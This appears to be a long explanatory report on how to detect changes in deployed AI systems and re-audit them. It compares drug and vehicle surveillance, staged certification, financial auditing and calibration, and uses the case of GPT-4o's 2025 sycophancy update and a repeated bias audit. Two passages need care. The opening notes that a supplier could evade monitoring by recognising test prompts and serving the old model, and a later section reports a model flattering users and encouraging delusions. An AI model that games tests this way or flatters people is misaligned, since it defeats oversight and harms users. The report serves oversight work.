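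None of these methods measures whether the answers have become worse. A harmless hardware switch can trigger an alarm, and a supplier could evade detection by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model. The cheapest methods are still useful for deciding when to run expensive tests. A company could check its rented model hourly for a few dollars a year and rerun its full set of regression tests when an alarm persists for a day. It would also need to run the full set occasionally without an alarm, because its customers can start asking different questions while the model stays the same.

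## How do drug and vehicle regulators find harms that testing missed?

A monitor can detect only what its owner chose to measure. Drug regulators have long had to find harms that nobody thought to measure, or that are too rare for a trial to reveal. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a single case. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, many countries began collecting reports about drugs already on sale. Regulators call this post-market surveillance, and they now also apply it to medical devices and driverless vehicles.

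### From reports to a signal

Surveillance often starts when a doctor, patient or company suspects that a product has caused harm and tells the regulator. In the US, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database.

The regulator usually doesn't know how many people used a product without trouble, so it can't calculate how often the product causes harm. It can still compare the reports about different products. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

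PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of a particular harm from the product and *b* is the number of its other reports. The same counts for all other products are *c* and *d*.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) started from 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports about them. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounted for 275 of these reports, of which 42 recorded an injury. The other devices had 668 reports, also with 42 injuries.

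PRR = (42/275) ÷ (42/668) = 15.3% ÷ 6.3% ≈ 2.4

By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal if there are three or more reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The glucose monitor qualifies, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 3.6. But a signal is only a reason to investigate, and this one looks weak. Almost half of the other reports concern one machine, bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes, and only three of its 319 reports recorded an injury. Without those reports, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the interval includes 1.

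The ratio can rise when a product improves. If DarioHealth halved its malfunction reports while injuries stayed the same, injuries would make up a larger share of its reports and the ratio would rise to 4.2. Some of the reports describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Babic and colleagues add that a maker may have many reports simply because it files them diligently.

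### Harms that nobody would think to report

Spontaneous reports work best for unusual harms. Thalidomide's limb defects were so unusual that doctors noticed the cluster. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common in older people, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any one of them. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events.

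To find a harm of this kind, researchers need to know what happened to everyone who used the product. A registry records every patient who receives it, including those who do well. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR metal hip implants after the registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Regulators can also order further studies after approval, and the FDA's Sentinel system searches existing health records for harms. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* says that post-approval trials and such records have revealed many safety problems in drugs, some of which led to withdrawals. AI devices in radiology have mostly had no comparable checks. Studies suggest that Viz.ai's stroke-detection software speeds up hospitals' work, but researchers did them out of academic interest, without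 a regulator asking for them.

### What the reports show about medical AI

A gradual loss of accuracy is more like Vioxx than thalidomide, because it can be seen only across many cases. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, there is no malfunction to report, since that should happen to one such patient in five. In an example from Babic and colleagues, the device gives the same 80% estimate for each of 100 patients, but only 30 are ill. The device is clearly wrong, but only someone who has all 100 results can see that. The FDA's reporting rules cover individual events, so this drift isn't reportable, which is the main reason Babic and colleagues judge the reporting system insufficient for AI.

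The reports that do arrive are often hard to use. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Two recorded a death, but in neither case had the family indicated that the device was to blame. HeartFlow reported an injury after its heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient, then traced the error to one of its analysts. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

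It is often unclear from medical device reports whether AI played any part in a problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 possibly involved AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events, which found that problems with how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients than other problems.

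A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a device works. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 had an adverse event on record by November 2024, but makers had recalled 40, including 26 with no adverse event on record. Software problems accounted for 85 of the 113 recalls of these devices. The evidence from before clearance was often limited too. The public summaries cited randomised trials for only six devices and patient outcomes for only three, so regulators had to rely more on surveillance after clearance.

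Babic and colleagues want makers to tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. Makers would also report how well the device works for different groups and whether similar patients get similar results. These performance figures seem more valuable than the reports of changes because, as they accept, the patients can change without the maker's knowledge, and the maker then couldn't report the change.

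In draft guidance from 2025, the FDA advises device makers to have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. This is only advice, and the legal duty to report still covers individual injuries and malfunctions. In 2026, when more than 1,500 AI devices had been authorised, *AEGIS* still said the FDA's database can't capture gradual degradation.

EU law requires makers of medical devices to run a surveillance system throughout each device's life. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* suggests that the maker of software that detects diabetic eye disease could do this by regularly comparing the images the software receives with those from its clinical validation. A check on inputs alone would miss a change in how doctors define the disease.

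### Reports from driverless vehicles

The EU asks more of companies that make driverless vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), they report at three speeds:

- Without delay, they report any collision during automated driving in which someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a set threshold.
- Within a month, they report other serious problems that they need to fix, such as a vehicle driving outside its approved conditions or failing to come to a safe stop.
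- Every year, they report totals for a longer list, which includes users' errors, cybersecurity problems and failures that required a remote operator.

The yearly totals are reported per hour or per kilometre of automated driving, which gives the authority the rates that the FDA can't calculate. Each year, the maker must also show that these results are consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale. Few schemes for AI treat the original assessment as a prediction to be checked every year in this way.

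In June 2026 a UN forum, with support from the EU, the US, China and Japan, approved rules for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers will need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring and reporting, and a recorder in each vehicle. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page for the proposal, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service reports than on fixed tests with pass marks.

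Much therefore depends on reporting that isn't ready yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group lists in-service monitoring among the items that need amendment or improvement. Guidance on applying the rules is still a draft. The regulation for approving vehicles can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

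Practice is behind the law in Europe too. CERTAIN, an EU-funded research project, is designing a system for in-service monitoring and reporting. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026), an account of the project, describes the safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Regular roadworthiness inspections can't provide that assessment because they weren't designed for complex automated driving. The project has specified what its monitoring system should do, but in April it was still preparing proposals on governance and the possible role of future inspections.

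### Widening permission in stages

Surveillance finds harm only after people have been exposed to it. Drug developers limit that exposure by testing a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and later thousands of patients. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for robots and vehicles, called dynamic certification. The certificate permits particular uses in particular contexts. A drone might at first be allowed to fly only over countryside in daylight, then at night or over towns if its record is good. The certifier can also narrow or withdraw the permission.

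For a delivery robot, testing would have three stages, and engineers could return to an earlier one whenever they learned something new:

1. In early-phase testing, they model the robot mathematically and run it in simulations.
2. In transitional testing, they put it in controlled real places, such as a closed-off part of a city, and deliberately look for situations in which it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, it works on ordinary streets under close supervision.

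The models can help set the conditions for wider use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone has to land wherever it loses its wireless connection, and the certifier accepts the risk to people below as long as the drone spends no more than 10% of its working time stranded. If reconnecting takes five minutes on average, the drone can lose its connection no more than once per 45 minutes of flight, on average. Engineers can measure how often the connection drops in a new district before the certifier allows deliveries there.

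Most thresholds are harder to set. A good record over fields is weak evidence of how well an aircraft will fly between tower blocks, and after a software update halfway through a stage, it is unclear how much of the earlier record still counts.

Severe accidents are also too rare for a small fleet to provide much evidence. European rules let makers of driverless vehicles use certain exemptions only if they register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, a limit that resembles a stage in a gradual rollout. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 km a year, they would cover 75 million km a year. Human drivers in Europe are involved in very roughly five deaths per billion kilometres. By the 3/*n* rule, the fleet would need to drive 600 million km without a death, which would take eight years, to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A certifier who wants to decide sooner has to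 rely on near misses and minor collisions, and assume that these predict serious ones.

In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It cites the availability of the technology and of suitable rules for steering and braking, and doesn't mention the safety record of the vehicles already in use. The limit reduced the number of people at risk, but under dynamic certification the safety record would have determined whether to lift it.

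### An update that reached everyone in two days

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by Friday all users had it. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

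The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Aircraft certifiers and the FDA also worry about cumulative effects like this.

The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight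 to the users' approval and released the model.

The warning came before the release, but from people whose opinion couldn't stop it. OpenAI announced several changes that address this. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The volunteer trials may help least, since volunteers could enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

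That A/B test was already a stage in the sense of dynamic certification, and it had plenty of participants. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 1% would be five million, far more than take part in any drug trial. But the test measured approval, which flattery increases, much as a drug trial that measured only whether patients liked the medicine would favour addictive painkillers.

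Measuring the harm itself takes more work. Suppose an update doubles the share of conversations in which the model encourages a dangerous decision, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, OpenAI would need about 235,000 conversations with each version. Five million users would supply them quickly, but somebody would have to judge all 470,000. Another language model could judge most of them, with experts correcting its errors on a sample, but only if somebody had thought to look for this harm.

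For software on this scale, each stage of a release probably has to set how long it lasts and what the new version is used for, as well as how many people receive it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might take weeks to develop, so a two-day trial would miss it however many people took part. A developer could also let a new version answer programming questions first and keep the old one for conversations about health or personal crises. Both measures would delay improvements, and the second requires software that can reliably tell these conversations apart.

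OpenAI could undo its mistake within days, but a surgeon can't do that with a faulty hip implant. Nor can a developer that has published a model's weights, because other people keep their copies. Users noticed this fault because it was conspicuous and they could show each other the answers. If an update had made the model's medical advice wrong 3% more often, each user would have seen only an occasional bad answer, much as each doctor saw only an occasional heart attack in a patient on Vioxx.

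## How do auditors vouch for something that keeps changing?

A company's finances change with every sale, yet investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion of its annual accounts. The auditor can't check every sale or foresee next month's losses. Accountants have agreed on what period an opinion covers, how large an error must be to matter, and how much earlier work an auditor may reuse. Auditors of computer systems have adopted many of these conventions.

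### A date or a period

A balance sheet shows what a company owned and owed on one date, such as 31 December. An income statement covers everything it earned and spent during the year, so the auditor needs evidence from the whole year.

Systems auditors make a similar distinction in SOC 2 reports, which cloud providers commission to reassure customers about security and privacy. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider had suitable controls on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also says whether those controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

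Most tests of AI systems support an opinion only on how the system performed on the date of the test. An auditor giving an opinion on a hiring tool over a whole year would need to know which version ran each day, what changed, and how the tool performed at several points in the year. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that a system that keeps learning may give different outputs when people later rely on it than it gave during the audit.

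Neither kind of opinion covers the future. When customers ask about the months since the last SOC 2 report, a cloud provider often sends them a "bridge letter" saying that its controls haven't changed materially. No auditor checks this letter. A company that rents a language model could hardly write one, because it may not know whether the supplier has changed the model.

### Materiality

Auditors look for material errors, meaning errors that could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They don't promise that the accounts are free of smaller ones. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, so for a company with a profit of €10 million the limit would be €500,000. Auditors also add up the errors that the company leaves uncorrected. Three errors of €200,000 that all inflate profit are material together, though each is below the limit. A small error can also be material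 because of its nature, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

An AI assessor could use the same idea to ignore trivial changes without letting them accumulate. Suppose the users of a hiring tool agree that its rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants may rise by at most 2 percentage points from the level in the first audit. Three updates that each add 0.8 points would together exceed the limit. Measuring from the first audit resembles comparing every version with the original to prevent bio-creep. But an AI system has no profit figure from which to calculate a limit, and no profession has agreed on a substitute.

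### Testing controls and reusing earlier work

A large company makes too many payments for an auditor to check them all, so the auditor tests the controls that should prevent errors, such as a rule that two managers approve each large payment. For an AI system, a control might be a rule that no new version goes live before it has passed a fairness test and a named manager has signed the result. Ema and colleagues distinguish audits of this kind, which examine an organisation's internal controls, from audits of the AI system itself.

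Testing controls suits systems that change often, because one control can cover hundreds of changes. If a company made 500 changes in a year, the auditor might pick 25 at random and look for the test result and the signature. Even if all 25 were in order, by the 3/*n* rule the company could have skipped the test for up to about 12% of changes. A control can also work as intended and still let a bad version through, as OpenAI's tests did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

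Auditors often test an automated control, such as a program that blocks duplicate payments, only once, because it should keep working the same way until someone changes it. In many cases, international auditing standards let them rely on an earlier year's test of an unchanged control, as long as they retest it at least every third audit. This reasoning fails for a learned system, which can drift even if nobody changes it.

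Auditors also spread their work over the year. They may test controls in September and then extend the results to 31 December by asking what has changed, testing some transactions from the last three months and looking into unusual figures. The longer the remaining period and the weaker the controls, the more they have to do. An AI auditor could likewise do a full assessment in September and rerun part of it in December, provided the company had kept a reliable list of changes.

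Certificates for management systems usually last three years. The certification body visits at least once a year to check part of the system, and examines all of it again before renewal. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, follow this pattern. At the yearly visit, auditors can confirm that a company still tests its models and handles complaints, but they don't certify any particular model.

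### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of a rented language model stays accurate. Each model played a venture capitalist who read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool and decided whether to invest, and if so, how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Of the six universities, Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology did not. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model.

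| Date | What Facchini tested | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Four models on one pitch | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | Six models on the same pitch | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | Six models on that pitch and five others | 194,400 |

The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total. By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, withdrew it on 14 May 2026 from the service that Facchini used. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but in October it announced that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

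In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later the gap was €12,966. Facchini measures such gaps with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For elite universities, *d* fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A preference for French names over white American ones (*d* = 0.30) disappeared, and the penalties for having studied in China or Britain shrank.

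The overall pattern of nine effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test. That test treats the 36 names as the sample, because 150 calls about one founder reveal little about how the model treats other names. It also corrects for testing nine effects at once. For the fall in the elite premium, the p-value was 0.029 when Facchini treated the calls as the sample, but 0.585 under the strictest test.

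It's hard to tell how much the results vary when nothing has changed, because Facchini repeated each model's run only once. GPT-4.1 looked stable, with an elite premium of 0.38 five weeks after the second round. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in those five weeks, and had earlier moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks. That change did survive the strictest test, but Facchini can't say whether it was lasting or noise. The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed between years is fairly good, but several runs in each year would make it stronger.

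Facchini gives further caveats. The 2025 responses don't record which model answered, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests. The prompts were identical in both years, which rules out a change in the test, but the outputs can't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran the model. Facchini formed the main hypotheses after seeing data from the first two rounds, did not check how people perceive the names, and studied only one task.

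The findings about replaced models are less open to doubt. Every model favoured elite founders in every run of the original pitch, but in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them €30,435 more when it invested. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them €9,403 more, so an auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

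Facchini argues that a bias like this is a property of a whole class of models, while an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date. One remedy is to audit a supplier's successive models as a class. This would probably have shown that they favour elite founders, but not by how much, since the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 on the same pitch.

### Audits triggered by changes

Facchini's other remedy is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, regardless of schedule. A company would record which version answered each request and treat a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. Suppliers would have to announce changes and name the version in every response.

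Suppliers currently promise much less. Facchini examined the public documents of six companies and found stated notice periods of up to six months for generally available models. Google stated none for its stable versions. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice for a model, half their stated period, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. On 8 October 2026, Google began to redirect requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 24 days after Facchini audited the older model.

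An audit triggered by that redirect would have come at the right time. But nobody announced a change to GPT-4.1 between the first two rounds, so a company that waited for a notice would have missed any change that occurred then. It would also need to rerun its tests at intervals or use one of the lightweight methods for detecting a changed model.

Since July 2023, New York City has let employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the percentage of applicants the tool selects from each sex or ethnic group, then divides it by the percentage for the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

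A yearly deadline is easy to understand and enforce, and it doesn't depend on suppliers' announcements. But it can leave people relying on a result for a model that has since been replaced. The law doesn't cover investment decisions or applicants' universities, but the same calculation can be applied to Facchini's figures to show what could happen. It gives founders from non-elite universities an impact ratio of about 0.89 under DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.63 under its successor. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If an employer's supplier made such a switch a month after the audit, the employer could keep using the old result for 11 more months.

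The choice of interval matters little if employers don't publish audits. Researchers from Cornell University and other organisations checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

### Continuous auditing, step by step

Continuous auditing means auditing in frequent, largely automated cycles. Internal auditors have long used it to scan payments for duplicates or fraud. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* notes that security and risk teams often depend on audit documents that describe how an AI system worked months ago. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, sets out continuous auditing as an alternative in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS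 104 008, 2026). One of the standard's hypothetical examples is an assistant that summarises customers' emails and drafts replies, and that might reveal personal data.

1. **Scoping.** The provider collects the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. Here, data protection law and the EU AI Act lead to the requirement that no readable personal data appear in the assistant's outputs or logs.
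2. **Measurable requirements.** The provider identifies the risks and chooses a measurement, a threshold and a frequency for each requirement. In the example, a program scans for names, email addresses and phone numbers, and may find them in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries.
3. **Triggers.** A new cycle starts every week and whenever the provider installs a new version. Other triggers can include drift, worse performance or a security problem.
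4. **Evidence.** Software takes the measurements and stores the results so that an auditor can trace each one back to a requirement. The provider in the example keeps them for 180 days.
5. **Status.** Software compares the results with the thresholds, and the system's status is confirmed, adjusted or revoked. The scan finds personal data in 0.3% of cases, so the assistant passes.

In ETSI's second example, a model that forecasts a shop's sales fails. The provider monitors its inputs with the population stability index,

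PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of the training data in category *i* and aᵢ is its share now. If three product groups went from 50%, 30% and 20% of sales to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index would be 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. The threshold in the example is 0.20. After three days above it, the index stands at 0.27 and the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The provider then has eight days to retrain the model.

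The provider can review the results itself, give an outside auditor access to them, or use them to obtain a certificate. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically as new data arrive. The AI Act doesn't require this method, but ETSI expects future European standards to require some form of continuous assessment.

A frequently updated status can still be wrong. If the scanner in the first example misses half of all leaks, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant should have failed. The more leaks the scanner misses, the better the assistant's result looks. ETSI requires providers to document such uncertainty, including errors by any AI in the testing tools, but a customer who sees only the word "conformant" won't know about it.

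### What cloud auditors learned

Researchers worked on continuous certification for cloud services years before ETSI wrote its specification. Sebastian Lins, who later co-wrote *AI Impermanence*, and two colleagues reviewed earlier methods and interviewed practitioners. They recommended auditing only selected criteria continuously. A program can check every few minutes whether a service is available or encrypts its connections, but someone has to visit the building to check whether guards control access.

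They also found that most existing methods didn't suit outside auditors, because companies had designed them for internal use, where the auditor can trust the company's data and connect directly to its systems. An outside auditor has to test the service from outside or rely on the provider's measurements. An auditor who relies on those measurements needs some protection against altered data.

Automated tests are also sometimes wrong. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes measured how often by deliberately making a cloud service violate a requirement and checking whether the tests detected it. An AI auditor could do the same with ETSI's email assistant by planting 200 invented names and phone numbers in its logs and counting how many the scanner found.

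### Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. Auditors would examine the companies' security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as their models. The proposal, from January 2026, warns that a correct conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It therefore matches the form of review to how fast each element changes:

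| What changes | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving elements | Governance, safety culture | In-depth assessment at intervals |
| Major events | New releases, serious incidents | Review after each event |
| Fast-changing elements | Behaviour of the model's interface, configuration | Continuous automated monitoring |

Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. If an auditor had concluded that a model was safe to release because it couldn't browse the web, that conclusion would lapse the day the company gave it a browser. A finding about the company's safety culture could remain valid.

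This is more flexible than a single expiry date for the whole audit. As with a safety case, though, someone has to notice that an assumption has failed, and the company will usually know first. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that differ partly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all such developers. The leading companies should soon reach the second, where auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they may gain from the proposal.

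### What reassessment costs

Frequent audits could be too expensive for small companies. Ema and colleagues suggest matching the depth and cost of an audit to the risk. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) warns that thorough tests can need so much computing and time that auditors have to test less and get weaker evidence.

Few organisations publish what a reassessment costs, but repeating a test can be very cheap. Facchini's prompt is about 150 words long, so 5,400 calls would cost roughly $3 at GPT-4.1's list prices. People's time costs far more, because someone has to design the test, investigate surprising results and decide what to do about them.

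Suppose, with invented figures, that a full audit costs €50,000, an automated rerun of the tests costs €500 including a quick review, and the supplier changes the model 12 times a year. A full audit after every change would cost €600,000 a year. Rerunning the tests after every change and doing two full audits would cost €106,000. This saves money only if the automated tests can identify the changes that need a full audit.

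### Who chooses the measurements

Companies pay their own financial auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The US then restricted such consulting and created a public board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways of paying for audits.

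Under ETSI's method, the provider also defines the requirements, chooses the measurements and runs the software. An outside auditor can question these choices, but a self-assessment doesn't have one. If the provider decides to accept a risk, ETSI leaves that risk out of the assessment. A financial auditor wouldn't let a company decide which of its debts to count. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria, which seems safer.

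Automation narrows the choice further, since ETSI accepts only requirements that yield a metric and that an auditor can check continuously. A provider can count leaked phone numbers much more easily than the times a chatbot humiliated someone. People could still examine the other requirements at longer intervals, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but a company that gets a status report every week may see less reason to pay for the slower examination.

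Auditors may also hesitate to take on this work, since heavy liability would deter them. Ema and colleagues ask who would be liable if an auditor approved the AI in a self-driving car and the car then crashed. They suggest considering insurance or exemptions, though exemptions that were too broad would give auditors less reason to be careful.

### What auditors can see

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. Facchini had black-box access, which was enough to detect a difference in GPT-4.1 but not to explain it.

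A company that rents a model usually has only limited access to it, and can't give its auditor more. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for audits, and added one about external components and suppliers in response to their comments. ETSI would link assessments so that a company's software can automatically query the supplier's latest results. Brundage and colleagues would let some auditors see secret material at the developer's offices under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors already handle secrets in similar ways, so confidentiality alone is a weak reason to refuse such access. But suppliers that don't promise a stable model in their contracts may not offer it unless large customers demand it or the law requires it.

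### How much change is too much

A certificate that lapses after a material change needs a definition of "material". ETSI requires stakeholders to approve the method of measurement again after "significant changes", and Brundage and colleagues call for a review after major ones. Without a threshold, a provider can call any of its own updates minor, and a cautious auditor can demand a new audit after every correction.

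Accountants don't have a precise rule either. Auditors start from 5% by habit and adjust it to the company and the people who will use the accounts. An AI auditor could also set a threshold for each use before seeing any results. ETSI asks providers to justify their thresholds by the system's purpose and risk. This is a reasonable start for a narrow task, but it would be far harder to do for a general chatbot with many uses.

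In Facchini's example, an investment fund might have decided in 2025 that a €5,000 shift in any group's average advantage would require a new audit. The premium for elite universities fell by about €4,000, which is below that limit. The premium for French names, roughly €11,000, disappeared, so the fund would have had to investigate. Since that change didn't pass the strictest test, the fund should start by testing many more French and American names.

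## How do measurement scientists check that a test still measures the same thing?

Suppose an assessor repeats a test after a year and the score has fallen from 84% to 79%. The system may have become worse, or the test may have become harder. Facchini avoided this doubt by reusing the same prompts, but few assessors can keep a test that fixed. Assessors replace questions that have leaked or become too easy, and they update the software that runs and marks the test. For example, the research group Epoch AI substantially upgraded its set-up for a programming test in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Comparing a January score with a March score would mix the effect of the upgrade with any difference between the models.

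### Reference weights and calibration

Metrologists, who study measurement, check an instrument by using it to measure something whose value is already known. A pharmacist who doubts a balance can put a 100-gram reference weight on it. If the balance shows 100.03 grams, the error is in the balance. Comparing an instrument's readings with a reference standard is called calibration. Somebody has to check the reference weight too, usually against a more accurate weight that a laboratory has compared with a national standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines traceability as an unbroken chain of such calibrations, with a stated uncertainty at each stage.

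A difference between two scores is evidence of change only if it is large compared with the test's uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates this uncertainty for a test of whether further training has changed a model's conduct. Each of 40 model variants answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, a variant's two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, even though the variant had not changed.

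Laboratories decide how often to recalibrate an instrument from its history. Suppose a balance may be wrong by at most 0.05 grams, the calibration is uncertain by 0.01 grams, and past checks show a drift of 0.004 grams a month. The balance could reach its limit after

(0.05 − 0.01) / 0.004 = 10 months,

so the laboratory might recalibrate it every eight. A simpler rule is to lengthen the interval each time the instrument passes and shorten it each time it fails. A laboratory with hundreds of similar balances can choose the interval at which, say, 95% of them still pass.

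Assessors could use the same calculation to choose the validity periods that Brecker and colleagues leave open. If a hiring tool's error rate has been rising by 0.3 points a month, is allowed to rise by 2 points in total, and is measured with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, the assessor should reassess the tool within five months. But this works only for gradual drift. Unlike the mechanism of a pharmacist's balance, a language model can be replaced overnight without the user being told, and assessors can then infer little about the new version from the old version's history.

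Laboratories also have a procedure for failed checks. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories measure reference materials between ordinary samples and decide beforehand what deviation counts as a failure. After a failure, they should pause, set aside every result since the last valid check, recalibrate, and report whether their conclusions hold without those results. An assessor who discovered that a marking program was faulty would likewise have to reconsider every certificate issued using it since the last valid check.

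### A frozen model as a reference weight

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the AI system as the instrument and a set of reference cases as the standard, so retesting the system amounts to recalibrating it. Retesting helps a hospital notice a change in the system if the cases and their marking have stayed the same. To check the test itself, an assessor needs a system whose ability is known to be constant.

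A frozen open-weight model could serve as a reference standard. Its weights are a file that the assessor can store and check for alterations with a checksum. In that respect, it is a better standard than the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram until 2019. The masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by roughly 50 micrograms over about a century, and nobody could tell which had changed.

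The assessor would run the frozen model alongside the system at every assessment. If the system falls from 84% to 79% while the frozen model falls from 70% to 66%, most of the system's drop probably comes from a change in the test.

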